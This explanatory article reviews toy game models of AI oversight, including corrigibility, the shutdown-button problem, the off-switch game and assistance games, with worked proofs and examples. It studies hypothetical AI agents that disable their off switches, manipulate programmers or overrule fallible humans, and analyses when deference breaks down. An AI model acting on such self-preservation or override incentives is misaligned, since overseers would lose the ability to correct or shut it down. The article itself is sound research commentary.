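# When simple game models of AI oversight mislead

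## Simple games as models of human oversight

Human oversight of an AI system is people's ability to see what the system is about to do, correct it and, if necessary, switch it off. Since the mid-2010s, some AI safety researchers have studied oversight with small mathematical games. A typical game has two players, a human (H) and a robot (R), which stands for any AI system. Each player has a few possible moves, and researchers work out which move is best for R. Depending on the game, that may be leaving the decision to H or disabling its own off switch. Several results reversed when a later researcher changed one assumption, and those disputes are hard to follow without knowing what the games assume.

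### Expected utility, priors and shared payoffs

In decision theory, an outcome's utility is a number that measures how good it is for someone. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. In the standard theory, a rational agent picks the action with the highest expected utility. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. R, an AI assistant, can book an expensive hotel room for its user, Alice, but doesn't know how much she would value it. R treats every value between −40 and 60 as equally likely, so the expected utility of booking is 10. Doing nothing has a utility of 0, so if these are the only two options, R books the room.

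R's prior is the set of probabilities it holds before it sees any evidence. When evidence arrives, R updates by dropping the possibilities that the evidence rules out and rescaling the rest so that they again add up to one. The new probability of A after learning E is p(A and E) / p(E), a rule that philosophers call conditionalization. Suppose Alice says she would like the hotel, and R is sure that she says this only when the booking has positive value for her. R's prior probability that the value is positive was 0.6. The remaining values run from 0 to 60 and average 30, and the probability that the booking is worth more than 30 rises from 0.3 to 0.3/0.6, or one half. If she had said the opposite, the average would have dropped to −20 and R would not have booked the hotel.

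A game is a decision problem in which each player's result also depends on what the others do. In many famous games the players' interests conflict, but in a game with shared payoffs every player gets the same score, so nobody gains at another's expense. Suppose R books a room in one of two towns while Alice buys a train ticket to one of them, and both score 1 if the towns match and 0 otherwise. Neither has a reason to deceive the other, but they can still fail because R may not know where Alice is going.

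### Corrigibility and the shutdown problem

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, gave the name "corrigible" to an AI system that cooperates when its makers try to correct it. They asked at least four things of such a system:

1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, the programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive the programmers.
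3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least reports the damage.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it and shut it down, also when it modifies itself or builds new systems.

Later definitions are shorter. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, require the system to follow a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) lists three reasons a system might need correction: the developers specified the wrong goal, the system generalised wrongly from its training to new situations, or the developers' preferences changed after they released it.

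The usual explanation for why a machine would resist oversight is Russell's line, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose R's only reward is 1 for delivering coffee, and there is a 1% chance that H switches R off on the way. R's expected reward is 0.99 if it leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch without penalty. R therefore has a reason to disable the switch even if it has no fear of death, and the same reasoning applies to any task that R cannot finish while it is off. Soares and colleagues extend the point to correction in general. An agent that maximises some utility function U will tend to protect U from change, since a future version of itself with other goals would score lower on U.

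To study the problem in miniature they considered an agent with a shutdown button. The programmers have a first attempt at the agent's ordinary goals, U_N, which may be flawed, and a second function that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine the two into one utility function U that meets five requirements:

1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down when someone presses the button.
2. U gives it no incentive to prevent the pressing.
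3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself, or to bring the pressing about in some other way.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subordinate or successor agents only if those also obey shutdown commands.
5. In all other respects the agent maximises U_N.

The second and third requirements are hard to meet together. If shutdown scores lower than carrying on, the agent gains by keeping people from pressing the button, and if it scores higher, the agent gains by getting someone to press it, perhaps by behaving badly on purpose. Making the two scores exactly equal, a method known as utility indifference, removes the simplest of these incentives but leaves the agent unwilling to give up anything to keep its successors under control. Soares and colleagues found no function that met all five requirements. Ten years later, *Corrigibility Transformation* still reported little progress on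 defining goals that are both useful and corrigible.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues (2016), gives R a different objective. It builds on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what a person values from their behaviour. A robot that watches a person make coffee every morning should learn to bring them coffee, without coming to want coffee itself. R's objective is therefore always to satisfy H's preferences, and R has to learn what those preferences are. The game shares the paper's title, or CIRL for short, but most later work calls it an assistance game.

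H's preferences depend on a parameter, θ, which H knows and R does not. Both players know the prior over θ and see the current state of the world. At each step both act, each observes the other's action, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on both actions. Both then receive the same reward, r(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state and a_H and a_R are the actions. The best pair of strategies maximises the expected sum of these rewards over time, with later rewards discounted. The order of moves varies between versions. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), H moves first at each step, so R can update on H's move before it acts. In the off-switch game, R moves first.

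An example from the CIRL paper shows how a shared reward can lead H to teach and R to learn without either being programmed to do so. H makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. R then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to H and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.51 and R starts with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. If H acts as though alone, she makes two paperclips, which are worth 1.02. R infers only that θ is above 0.5, which gives an average of 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, for a total of 46.92. If H makes one of each instead, R can infer that she values the two almost equally and make 50 of each, for a total of 51. H's own move is worth 0.02 less, but the total is about 4 higher.

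They follow if R reads the mixed pair as H meant it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state that the optimal pair of strategies is the best H and R could do if they coordinated perfectly in advance, and that a real system would have to cope with a partner whose strategy it does not know.

Economists have long studied a related problem, in which an employer sets incentives for an employee whose interests may conflict with the employer's. An assistance game rules out this conflict by construction, so anything that goes wrong between H and R must come from what they do not know or from mistakes.

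### Why researchers turned to small games

This work began before the systems it was meant to address existed. Programmers could easily make the agents of 2015 shut down at the press of a button. As Soares and colleagues point out, the difficulty begins with an agent that can consider disabling the shutdown code or talking the programmers out of using it, and nobody had such an agent to experiment on. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) describes finding the right conceptual models as a major challenge for the field, because researchers could only guess at the technology and algorithms of future systems.

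*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes how informal arguments about whether machines would resist shutdown led to opposite conclusions. Some people saw no reason for a machine to resist unless someone programmed it to preserve itself, while others expected self-preservation to emerge as a means to almost any goal. The paper proposes defining a formal decision problem, solving it, and varying its structure to see how the robot's behaviour changes.

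*Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records a 2019 public exchange in which a very simple formal model failed to settle the disagreement. Russell described an agent whose only reward comes from fetching coffee, a human with some small probability of switching the agent off, and a button that switches off the human. The optimal policy includes pressing the button. Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, replied that only a very foolish designer would leave safeguard terms out of the objective, and that the robot has no reason to protect itself once it has delivered the coffee. The neuroscientist Tony Zador asked who had decided that attacking the human was optimal, since humans might retaliate. Russell compared this to denying that 2 + 2 is 4 because one of the twos might have been a three.

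Neither critic found an error in the mathematics. They doubted that anyone would build a machine with those payoffs and options, and a proof cannot settle that. Russell's better evidence came from outside the model. Facebook itself had maximised clicks on a platform reaching billions of people, and later had to drop that objective. This shows that capable designers do choose wrong objectives, but it also fits LeCun's view that they can replace such objectives, at least while the system does not resist.

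Researchers also disagreed about the idea that R should be uncertain about its goal. Soares and colleagues dismissed it with the example of a system that has to maximise the inner satisfaction of all humans but is uncertain what satisfies them. The system would investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. A year later the off-switch paper proved that an uncertain R never loses by deferring to a rational H. Both can be right because they involve uncertainty about different things. In the drug example the programmers have described human values wrongly and R is uncertain only about the details within that description, while in the theorem R is uncertain about H's true utility.

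### How a model can mislead

All of these are toy models, meaning simplified mathematical models built to isolate one mechanism rather than to describe a real system in detail. Soares and colleagues use the term and had no plans to attach their button to a real machine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the off-switch game to the Prisoner's Dilemma, which also represents many more complicated situations.

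A reversal occurs when changing one assumption of a model reverses its conclusion. For the coffee robot, disabling the switch was worth 1 and leaving it alone was worth 0.99. With a penalty of 0.02 for touching the switch, disabling it is worth only 0.98, so R leaves it alone. With a penalty of 0.005, R still disables it. An assumption is critical if replacing it with a more realistic one would reverse the conclusion. The assumption that R can touch the switch without penalty is therefore critical if a realistic penalty would be large enough to change R's choice. The choice of drink is not critical, because replacing coffee with tea gives the same result.

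A model may mislead because its theorem is wrong, meaning that some step of the proof does not follow and the conclusion fails even in the game as defined. A critic who believes this has to find the faulty step.

More often the theorem is right, but its assumptions do not hold for the systems people care about. Neth accepts the proof that R defers, but objects that it needs an R that maximises expected utility, is certain to update by conditionalization and has perfect access to H's actual preferences. Exact conditionalization is computationally intractable in general, so a real system would at best approximate it. Such a criticism must also show that the result depends on the doubtful assumption, because an unrealistic assumption may make little difference to the result. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original paper's assumptions about R's beliefs and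 H's errors typically unrealistic, then derives R's choice for arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary kinds of irrationality.

People also sometimes quote a correct theorem as if it proved more than it does. Russell's coffee model shows what is optimal for one goal in one small world. In a magazine interview that LeCun quoted during the 2019 exchange, Russell said that a machine with "any goal whatsoever" has a reason to preserve its own existence. That may be true of most goals, but showing it requires an argument that the coffee model does not contain. Optimists can overreach in the same way. In the off-switch paper, R's incentive to defer depends on both R's uncertainty about what H prefers and H's competence at choosing accordingly. Anyone who repeats only that uncertain machines let people switch them off leaves out the condition about H's competence.

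Nearly all reversals in the literature on oversight games come from overstated conclusions or assumptions that do not hold, and faulty proofs are rare.

### The assumptions to remove

The authors of the off-switch game named several of its simplifications themselves, among them the single human, the single decision and the absence of misspecification, meaning a mismatch between R's model and the real human. Later researchers have taken such assumptions away, mostly one at a time:

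- **A reliable human.** H approves a proposal exactly when it is good for her. Alice never misreads the price of the hotel.
- **A correct model of values.** H's true preferences are among those that R considers possible, and R interprets her behaviour correctly.
- **Shared information.** H knows everything relevant that R knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, found this assumption in almost all earlier analysis of the shutdown problem.
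- **One round with free questions.** R decides once, and asking Alice costs neither her nor R anything.
- **Fixed preferences.** The parameter θ never changes, although, as Neth remarks, R's proposal might itself alter what Alice wants.
- **One human and one robot.** Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, let R act for several people with different payoffs, who may then have reason to mislead it.

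## The off-switch game and why its robot defers

In its basic form, the off-switch game makes all of these assumptions, and they are the reason its proof takes only a few lines.

### The rules

R has one possible action in mind, a, and U_a is the value of that action to H. H knows U_a. R has only a probability distribution over it, but its goal is to maximise H's utility, whatever that turns out to be. R moves first and has three options:

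- **Act (a).** R carries out the action without giving H a chance to stop it, for instance by disabling the off switch.
- **Wait (w(a)).** R tells H what it proposes to do and leaves the decision to her. This is what deference means in the game.
- **Switch off (s).** R switches itself off.

If R waits, H either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Both players receive the same payoff:

| R's move | H switches R off | H lets R go ahead |
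|---|---|---|
| Waits | 0 | U_a |
| Acts | U_a | U_a |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

The zero is only a reference point. A negative U_a means that H would be better off with R switched off.

The game also makes assumptions that might not hold in practice. R describes its plan truthfully and, if H approves, carries out exactly that plan. H understands the proposal well enough to know whether it is good for her. R's uncertainty need not be about H's tastes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that H may know a fact about the world that R doesn't. For example, Alice may have heard that the hotel is next to a building site.

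### Proof that R never loses by deferring

Let π(U_a) be the probability that H lets the action proceed when its value is U_a. If R waits, its expected payoff is E[π(U_a)U_a], because the cases in which H switches R off contribute nothing. If R doesn't ask, the best it can do is act when E[U_a] is positive and switch itself off otherwise, which gives max(E[U_a], 0). The incentive to defer is the difference:

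Δ = E[π(U_a)U_a] − max(E[U_a], 0)

Subtracting the larger of two numbers gives the smaller of the two differences, so the same quantity can be written as

Δ = min( E[−U_a(1 − π(U_a))], E[U_a π(U_a)] )

The expression with 1 − π compares waiting with acting at once, which have different results only when H stops R. The other expression compares waiting with switching off, which have different results only when H lets R proceed.

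A rational H lets the action proceed exactly when U_a is at least 0. Whenever she stops R, U_a is negative, so waiting has avoided a loss. Whenever she lets R proceed, U_a is zero or more, so waiting has done at least as well as switching off. Neither average can be negative, and therefore

Δ = min( Pr(U_a < 0) · E[−U_a | U_a < 0], Pr(U_a > 0) · E[U_a | U_a > 0] ) ≥ 0

If R gives some probability both to U_a being positive and to U_a being negative, both terms are above zero and waiting is the only optimal move. If R is sure the action cannot hurt H, Δ is 0 and acting at once is just as good.

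The proof holds for any distribution of R's beliefs, even if those beliefs are inaccurate. H does not need to know how good the action is, but she must always judge correctly whether it is better than doing nothing.

### The hotel example with a reliable Alice

The hotel is worth anything from −40 to 60 to Alice, so booking it outright has an expected utility of 10. If R asks her first, Neth calculates a 60% chance that she approves, in which case the hotel is worth 30 on average, and a 40% chance that she refuses and gets 0. Deferring is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, and Δ is 18 − 10 = 8. Δ also equals the expected loss that Alice prevents, since the hotel is bad for her 40% of the time, by 20 on average, and 0.4 × 20 = 8.

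Neth then makes R more confident, with values between −10 and 90. Booking outright is worth 40 and deferring is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5, so R still defers, but Δ has fallen to 0.5. The chance of a bad booking has fallen to a quarter of what it was, and the incentive to defer has fallen to a sixteenth, because greater confidence makes bad bookings both rarer and milder. For any range 100 wide in which the chance p of a bad booking is at most one half, Δ equals 50p².

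| Range of U_a | Chance that booking is bad | Book at once | Defer | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 to 50 | 50% | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| −40 to 60 | 40% | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| −10 to 90 | 10% | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 to 99 | 1% | 49 | 49.005 | 0.005 |

The incentive to ask also shrinks as R grows confident that the hotel is bad. If the values range from −60 to 40, R would not book on its own, and Δ is again 8. Asking helps in this case because Alice approves good bookings that R would have missed.

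Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern when R's belief is a normal distribution. Δ rises with the standard deviation σ and falls as the mean moves away from 0. It is about 0.4σ when the mean is 0, and less than 0.01σ when the mean is two standard deviations from 0.

The theorem thus guarantees the sign of the incentive but not its size. If Alice is reliable and asking her has no drawbacks, the sign is enough, because R picks the better option however small the difference. In the last row of the table, though, R would book without asking her if asking had any drawback worth more than 0.005, such as taking a moment of her time or a small chance that she answers wrongly.

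### Good's theorem on free information

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call their reasoning "exactly analogous to the theorem of non-negative expected value of information". The statistician I. J. Good published the best-known proof of that theorem in 1967. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) describes two forerunners, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

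Suppose an agent has to choose one action f from a finite set. It can choose now, or it can first learn which of several possibilities E is true, where exactly one of them must be. Good's theorem states that

Σ p(E) · max E[f | E] ≥ max E[f]

where the sum runs over the possibilities and each maximum runs over the actions. The left side is the value of learning first and the right side is the value of choosing now. To see why it holds, take the action that looks best now. Whatever the agent learns, that action is still available, so the best choice after learning is at least as good as sticking with it. The expected utility of sticking with it, averaged over everything the agent might learn, is the same as it was at the start. Learning therefore cannot lower the agent's expected utility, and it raises it if some possible answer would make a different action strictly better.

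The theorem has conditions, which Neth sets out:

- The agent maximises expected utility.
- Learning is free, in the sense that it changes neither the available actions nor how much the agent values their outcomes.
- The agent learns exactly one of a set of mutually exclusive possibilities that together cover every case.
- The agent is certain that it will update by conditionalization.

In the hotel example, R would book only if Alice said yes, so learning her answer first is worth 18, the same as deferring.

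Deferring to Alice is different from learning her answer, because an R that has deferred cannot book after she says no, as it could if it had only learned her answer. The difference doesn't matter if Alice is rational, since R would always want to do what she chose. Neth shows that it does matter once her answers can mislead, and Good's theorem then supports listening to Alice but not deferring to her.

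### A human who answers at random

R's uncertainty about H's values gives it a reason to defer only if R can learn more before the decision, and in this game it can learn more only through H's choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recall the standard result that an agent unable to learn more about its reward can replace all the rewards it considers possible with their average and behave exactly as before. If R can only book or not book, it will treat a hotel worth anything from −40 to 60 the same as a hotel worth exactly 10.

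Suppose Alice approves with a fixed probability p, whatever the hotel is worth. Deferring is then worth pE[U_a], which cannot exceed max(E[U_a], 0). With p = 0.6, she approves exactly as often as the rational Alice did, but deferring is now worth 6 instead of 18. Δ is −4, so R books without asking, even though it is just as uncertain as before.

The difference lies in how closely Alice's answer follows the value of the hotel. For any H,

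E[π(U_a)U_a] = E[π(U_a)] · E[U_a] + Cov(π(U_a), U_a)

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how strongly two quantities rise and fall together. For the rational Alice this is 0.6 × 10 + 12 = 18. If her answers are random the covariance is 0, and only the 6 remains.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a random human to lightning. If lightning might strike R before it books the hotel, the strike tells R nothing about the hotel, and R has an incentive to install a lightning rod. The 1% chance of shutdown in the coffee example works the same way, because it doesn't depend on whether fetching the coffee is a good idea. At best, an R facing a random human is indifferent, for instance when H always approves an action that R would have taken anyway. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the indifference that Soares and colleagues arrived at in their work on the shutdown button.

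### An R that is certain of the answer

Now suppose that R is certain that U_a equals some number u. The averages disappear and Δ = uπ(u) − max(u, 0), which gives:

- Δ = −u(1 − π(u)) if u is positive
- Δ = uπ(u) if u is negative

Neither expression can be above zero. For a good action, Δ is 0 only if H is sure to approve it, and for a bad action, only if she is sure to refuse it. If R is certain that the hotel is worth 10 and Alice approves good hotels 90% of the time, deferring is worth 9 and Δ is −1, so R books without asking.

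Equation 4 of the paper swaps these two expressions, giving −U_a(1 − π) for negative values and U_aπ for positive ones. In the example above, that formula would make Δ equal to 9. It would also imply that an R certain of U_a could never lose by deferring to anyone, however irrational. The 2017 conference version by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues has the same order. The swap looks like a slip in writing out the cases, because they conclude that deferring is optimal for an R certain of U_a only if H is rational, which follows from the correct formula.

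Even with a rational H, deferring only ties for best if R is certain what she wants. R then has no reason to disable the switch or to keep it working, and the slightest doubt about H's judgement makes ignoring her the better choice. If R is uncertain, deferring can still be best when H makes some mistakes. In the first hotel example Δ is 8, so Alice's mistakes would have to lower the payoff by more than 8 on average before R did better by booking without asking her.

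### The price of making R more uncertain

A designer might then want to make R as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined this with a modified game in which a designer programs R for a customer they have not met. Customers' values for U_a follow a normal distribution, which the designer knows from market research, and each customer gives R a noisy estimate of her own value. The designer can program R to treat the estimate as noisier than it is, so that R learns less from it and remains more uncertain.

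The average value to the customer was highest when R weighted the estimate correctly. Making R more uncertain than that strengthened its incentive to wait but lowered the value it produced, and the value fell faster when R had more actions to choose from.

Extra options make this worse because H can accept or reject what R proposes but cannot propose anything herself. If R disregards most of the evidence about which of twenty hotels would suit Alice, it will often propose the wrong one. Alice can reject it, but that doesn't get her a good hotel. The paper concludes that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one ineffective, and that incentives for oversight will probably be harder to create as an AI system's decisions become more complex.

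### Limits the authors stated

Besides the single human, the single decision and the absence of misspecification, the authors named an "important limitation" that is easier to overlook: H's use of the off switch is R's only source of information about what she wants. If R had another source, it might do better to disable the switch, learn from that source and then decide for itself. They also left out of the model a cost for disabling the switch, a wider choice of moves for R, and an H who is unsure what R plans to do. They expected, but did not prove, that the central idea, that agents should be uncertain about the quality of their actions, would hold in more complicated situations.

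The model also assumes that R already has the goal of maximising H's utility, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it has "by design". Their proof is about what such a machine would do, and how to build one is a separate problem. An R with some other goal, such as fetching coffee, gains nothing from learning that H would rather it stopped.

### "Provably beneficial" AI

Stuart Russell, one of the paper's authors, has used the result in a broader argument for a new kind of AI. Neth quotes Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, in which Russell calls the off-switch problem "the core of the problem of control for intelligent systems".

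Russell makes the most careful version of the case in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, where he writes that "at least in simple cases" one can design agents that are "provably beneficial under certain reasonable (if not strictly true) assumptions". "Provably beneficial" here means that H can expect a higher reward with the robot available than without it, whatever her actual reward function is. A slightly weaker claim is easy to check in the off-switch game. If R waits and H is rational, she gets U_a when it is positive and 0 otherwise, so she never does worse than with R switched off. But the same would be true of a machine that proposed actions at random, as long as it always waited for her answer. H's own faultless veto protects her, and the theorem shows that R has a reason to leave the veto to her. Russell also writes that "Turing may rest easier", referring to Alan Turing's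 1951 suggestion that people might keep machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments.

Some other accounts of the result leave out its conditions. In a set of slides, Russell (2019) follows the game tree with the lines "Theorem: robot has a positive incentive to allow itself to be switched off" and "Theorem: robot is provably beneficial". Neither line mentions a rational human. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that helped fund the research, described the paper as being on "ensuring an AI's off-switch is always accessible", although the paper is about R's incentives and does not show how to keep an actual switch accessible.

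In the New York Times, Russell (2019) claimed that uncertainty about objectives implies that "no matter how intelligent they become, machines will always defer to humans". The only thing in the game that might represent intelligence is how much R knows about U_a. A more intelligent R would presumably know more, and a well-informed R has less to gain from asking, as the hotel table shows. It would still defer to an H who never made a mistake, but real people make mistakes, so greater intelligence could end its deference to them.

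Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, applies the idea to "AI systems of arbitrary intelligence" and states that a robot uncertain about human preferences has a nonnegative incentive to let people switch it off. As worded, this is false, because when Alice answered at random, R was uncertain about her preferences and its incentive was −4. The same essay discusses human irrationality, conflicts between several people and changing preferences as open research problems. The proof assumes that H is rational, so the general claim about deference remains open until the problem of human irrationality is solved.

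*The Veto Variable* (2026) gives a more exact summary, which requires that H's interventions be sufficiently rational and that R's uncertainty be calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. The original theorem does not require calibration, since even a badly overconfident R defers to a perfectly rational H if R has any doubt left. Calibration matters when H can err, because R then compares the harm it expects from her mistakes with the harm it expects from its own.

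## When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not expect R to defer to everyone. They describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and argue that the car should not offer such a young child an obvious way to turn it off. The car is fairly sure that it should drive safely to the school, and the toddler is unlikely to notice a problem with its driving or respond sensibly to one. The argument depends on the toddler's poor judgement, so it would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

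### The noisy-human theorem

For less extreme cases, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a noisily rational H, who usually picks the better option and errs more often when the options are close in value. She approves an action worth U_a with probability

π(U_a) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U_a/β))

where β measures how error-prone she is. At β = 0 she is always right, and as β grows her answers approach a coin toss. With β = 10, Alice approves a hotel worth 30 about 95% of the time, but a hotel worth 5 only 62% of the time.

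If R's belief about U_a is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its incentive to defer is

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C)

- **σ²** is the variance of R's belief, which measures how uncertain R is.
- **E[π′]** is the average slope of π. It measures how much likelier H is to approve when the action gets slightly better.
- **|μ|** is the distance of R's best guess from zero. It is what R would expect to lose if H overruled it for no reason.
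- **Pr(C)** is the probability that H corrects R, either by stopping an action that R would have taken or by approving one that R would have dropped.

The formula follows from a property of the normal distribution: the covariance of U_a with any smooth function f(U_a) equals σ²E[f′]. Deferring is therefore worth μE[π] + σ²E[π′]. If μ is positive, R could have had μ by acting at once, and subtracting it leaves −μ(1 − E[π]) beside the covariance. Here 1 − E[π] is the probability that H stops R. If μ is negative, R would have switched itself off for 0, and the remaining term is μE[π], where E[π] is the probability that H lets R proceed. (The paper's proof sketch swaps the two cases, but the theorem is correct.)

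The term |μ|Pr(C) is thus the expected value R would lose if H made corrections at random, and σ²E[π′] is the value R gains because H's corrections depend on how good the action is. When μ is 0, the loss is zero, and R defers to any noisily rational H, however erratic. If H tends to be less likely to approve better actions, E[π′] is negative and R never defers.

The theorem doesn't depend on the curve chosen for π. Suppose Alice estimates the hotel's value with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 40, and approves when her estimate is positive. R's σ is 30.

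| R's mean μ | σ²E[π′] | \|μ\|Pr(C) | Δ | Δ if Alice never erred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.0 | 4.2 | 2.8 | 7.6 |
| 40 | 5.2 | 8.5 | −3.3 | 1.3 |

The two rows differ only in R's optimism about the hotel. Alice is equally error-prone in both, and R's uncertainty is equally wide. The optimistic R expects fewer corrections, 21% instead of 42%, but expects to lose 40 instead of 10 from each groundless one, so it books without asking.

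### An error rate for Alice

Neth uses a simpler kind of mistake, in which Alice gives the wrong answer with probability ε, whatever the hotel is worth. In the confident case, where the value lies between −10 and 90, the hotel is good with probability 0.9 and then worth 45 on average. Otherwise it is bad, by 5 on average, and Alice approves it only by mistake. Deferring is worth

0.9(1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

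Booking at once is worth 40, so R stops asking when ε exceeds 0.5/41, or about 1.2%. When the value lies between −40 and 60, deferring is worth

0.6(1 − ε) × 30 − 0.4ε × 20 = 18 − 26ε

and booking is worth 10. R then keeps asking until ε reaches 8/26, or about 31%. An Alice who is wrong 5% of the time gets a say in the uncertain case and none in the confident one.

A mistake costs the full size of U_a, whether Alice refuses a good hotel or approves a bad one. The highest error rate that R tolerates is therefore its incentive to ask a perfect Alice, divided by the average size of U_a. For a range 100 wide with a chance p of at most one half that booking is bad, this comes to p² / (p² + (1 − p)²):

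| Chance that booking is bad | Highest error rate at which R still asks |
|---|---|
| 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 10% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 0.01% |

If H makes any mistakes at all, a sufficiently confident R will not defer, however low the error rate. No fixed amount of uncertainty in R guarantees deference either. To predict whether R will defer, a designer needs to know both R's confidence and H's reliability.

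### Which mistakes matter

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* drops the normal distribution and the particular curve for H's errors. It replaces them with five statistics:

- p, the probability that the action is good
- g, its average value when it is good
- b, the average size of the loss when it is bad
- r₊, the probability that H judges a good action correctly
- r₋, the probability that she judges a bad one correctly

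The formula in the paper's main theorem contains a slip. It uses r₋ where it needs 1 − r₋, and as printed it would make asking a perfectly rational H worth no more than acting at once. The comparison is short enough to derive afresh. Acting is worth pg − (1 − p)b. Deferring is worth pr₊g − (1 − p)(1 − r₋)b, because R then carries out the good actions that H approves and the bad ones that she approves by mistake. Deferring beats acting when

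(1 − p)r₋b > p(1 − r₊)g

The left side is the loss that H prevents by stopping bad actions, and the right side is the gain she loses by stopping good ones. Deferring beats switching off when pr₊g > (1 − p)(1 − r₋)b. If both error rates are ε, the first condition gives the same limits of 1.2% and 31%.

The two rates have very different effects on a confident R. Suppose Alice approves every good hotel but also half of the bad ones. In the confident case, she prevents a loss of 0.25 and forfeits nothing from good hotels, so R asks her. A stricter Alice who stops every bad hotel but also refuses 2% of the good ones prevents a loss of 0.5 but forfeits 0.81, so R books without asking. R tolerates the careless supervisor because it would have booked those bad hotels anyway. This is the wrong way round for safety, since the stricter Alice catches twice as many bad bookings.

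The five statistics are enough only if H's mistakes are unrelated to how much is at stake, although the paper claims they are enough for any belief and any pattern of human error. Suppose Alice tosses a coin whenever the hotel's value is within 8 of zero, and is otherwise always right. In the confident case she is wrong 8% of the time, and the five statistics give a Δ of −1.5, which implies that R should not ask. That figure counts each good hotel she refuses as a loss of 45, when the ones she refuses are worth only 4 on average. The correct Δ is 0.18, so R should ask. Errors on close calls reduce the value of deferring far less than the same number of errors spread evenly, so the error rate alone is little help in deciding whether R should defer to a noisily rational human.

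### A signalling game with a fallible sender

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that the 2017 analysis treats an irrational human as someone who tries to minimise her own utility. This doesn't affect the mathematics when there are only two options, because picking the worse one is the same as minimising utility. Their more serious objection is that R never learns anything about H's preferences before it decides.

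In their version, H first sends R a message made up of her choices between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes that differ in the amount of butter. R estimates her utility function from these choices and then considers replacing her usual recipe with a new one. It can make the change, do nothing, or leave the decision to her. H is boundedly rational, meaning she chooses sensibly within the limits of her abilities. Random noise affects both her original choices and her final decision.

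Two results of the original game carry over. R never loses by deferring to a rational H, and it never defers to a boundedly rational H if it is certain of her utility. If H is boundedly rational and R is uncertain, whether R defers depends on how noisy H's decisions are and how uncertain R is. R's uncertainty is therefore necessary for deference to a fallible H, but not sufficient.

Benavoli and colleagues then simulated 1,000 utility functions, each with 30 noisy choices for R to learn from. An R that kept only its best estimate of H's utility, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Their proof already implied this, so the simulation adds little evidence, but it shows engineers that an R whose learning method produces no measure of uncertainty will overrule H even when it is badly wrong about her tastes.

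In the off-switch game, R cares only about H's utility, and it has an incentive to permit oversight only if it is uncertain about H's values. This condition is specific to that model. *The Oversight Game* (2025) generalizes the off-switch game to a model in which R learns when to ask from the rewards it receives. There, R can have an incentive to permit oversight without being uncertain about H's values.

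A person may also seem to make mistakes when she simply cannot compare the options. A follow-up paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), considers a person who cannot rank two options, perhaps because one hotel is quiet and the other is central. If R insists on an answer, she may choose at random and choose differently next time, and R will treat her as an unreliable judge. Developers commonly train language models on forced choices of this kind. Letting people answer that they cannot compare the options would remove this source of apparent error, but people would still make real mistakes.

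### Refusing free information

One of Neth's two objections to the claim that an uncertain R will defer is that R may choose not to learn what Alice thinks, even when that information is free. The theorem on free information assumes that R maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update correctly, and a real system may lack either property.

*Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) explains how an agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes can end up avoiding evidence. It uses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak. To value a gamble, the agent starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by r(x), where x is the probability of getting at least that improvement. In ordinary expected utility, r(x) = x. If r(x) = x² instead, a 50% chance counts as only 25%, so a coin toss that pays $10 or nothing is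 worth $2.50, and the agent prefers a certain $5.

Suppose such an agent holds one of 100 lottery tickets. It can take $1,000 for certain, or a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11 and $1,000 on the rest. It values the gamble at about $990, so it takes the certain $1,000. If it learned that its ticket was among the first 11, it would value the gamble at about $1,650 and switch. Both options pay $1,000 on the other tickets, so finding out whether its ticket is among the first 11 would give it the same payoffs as taking the gamble. The agent therefore prefers not to find out.

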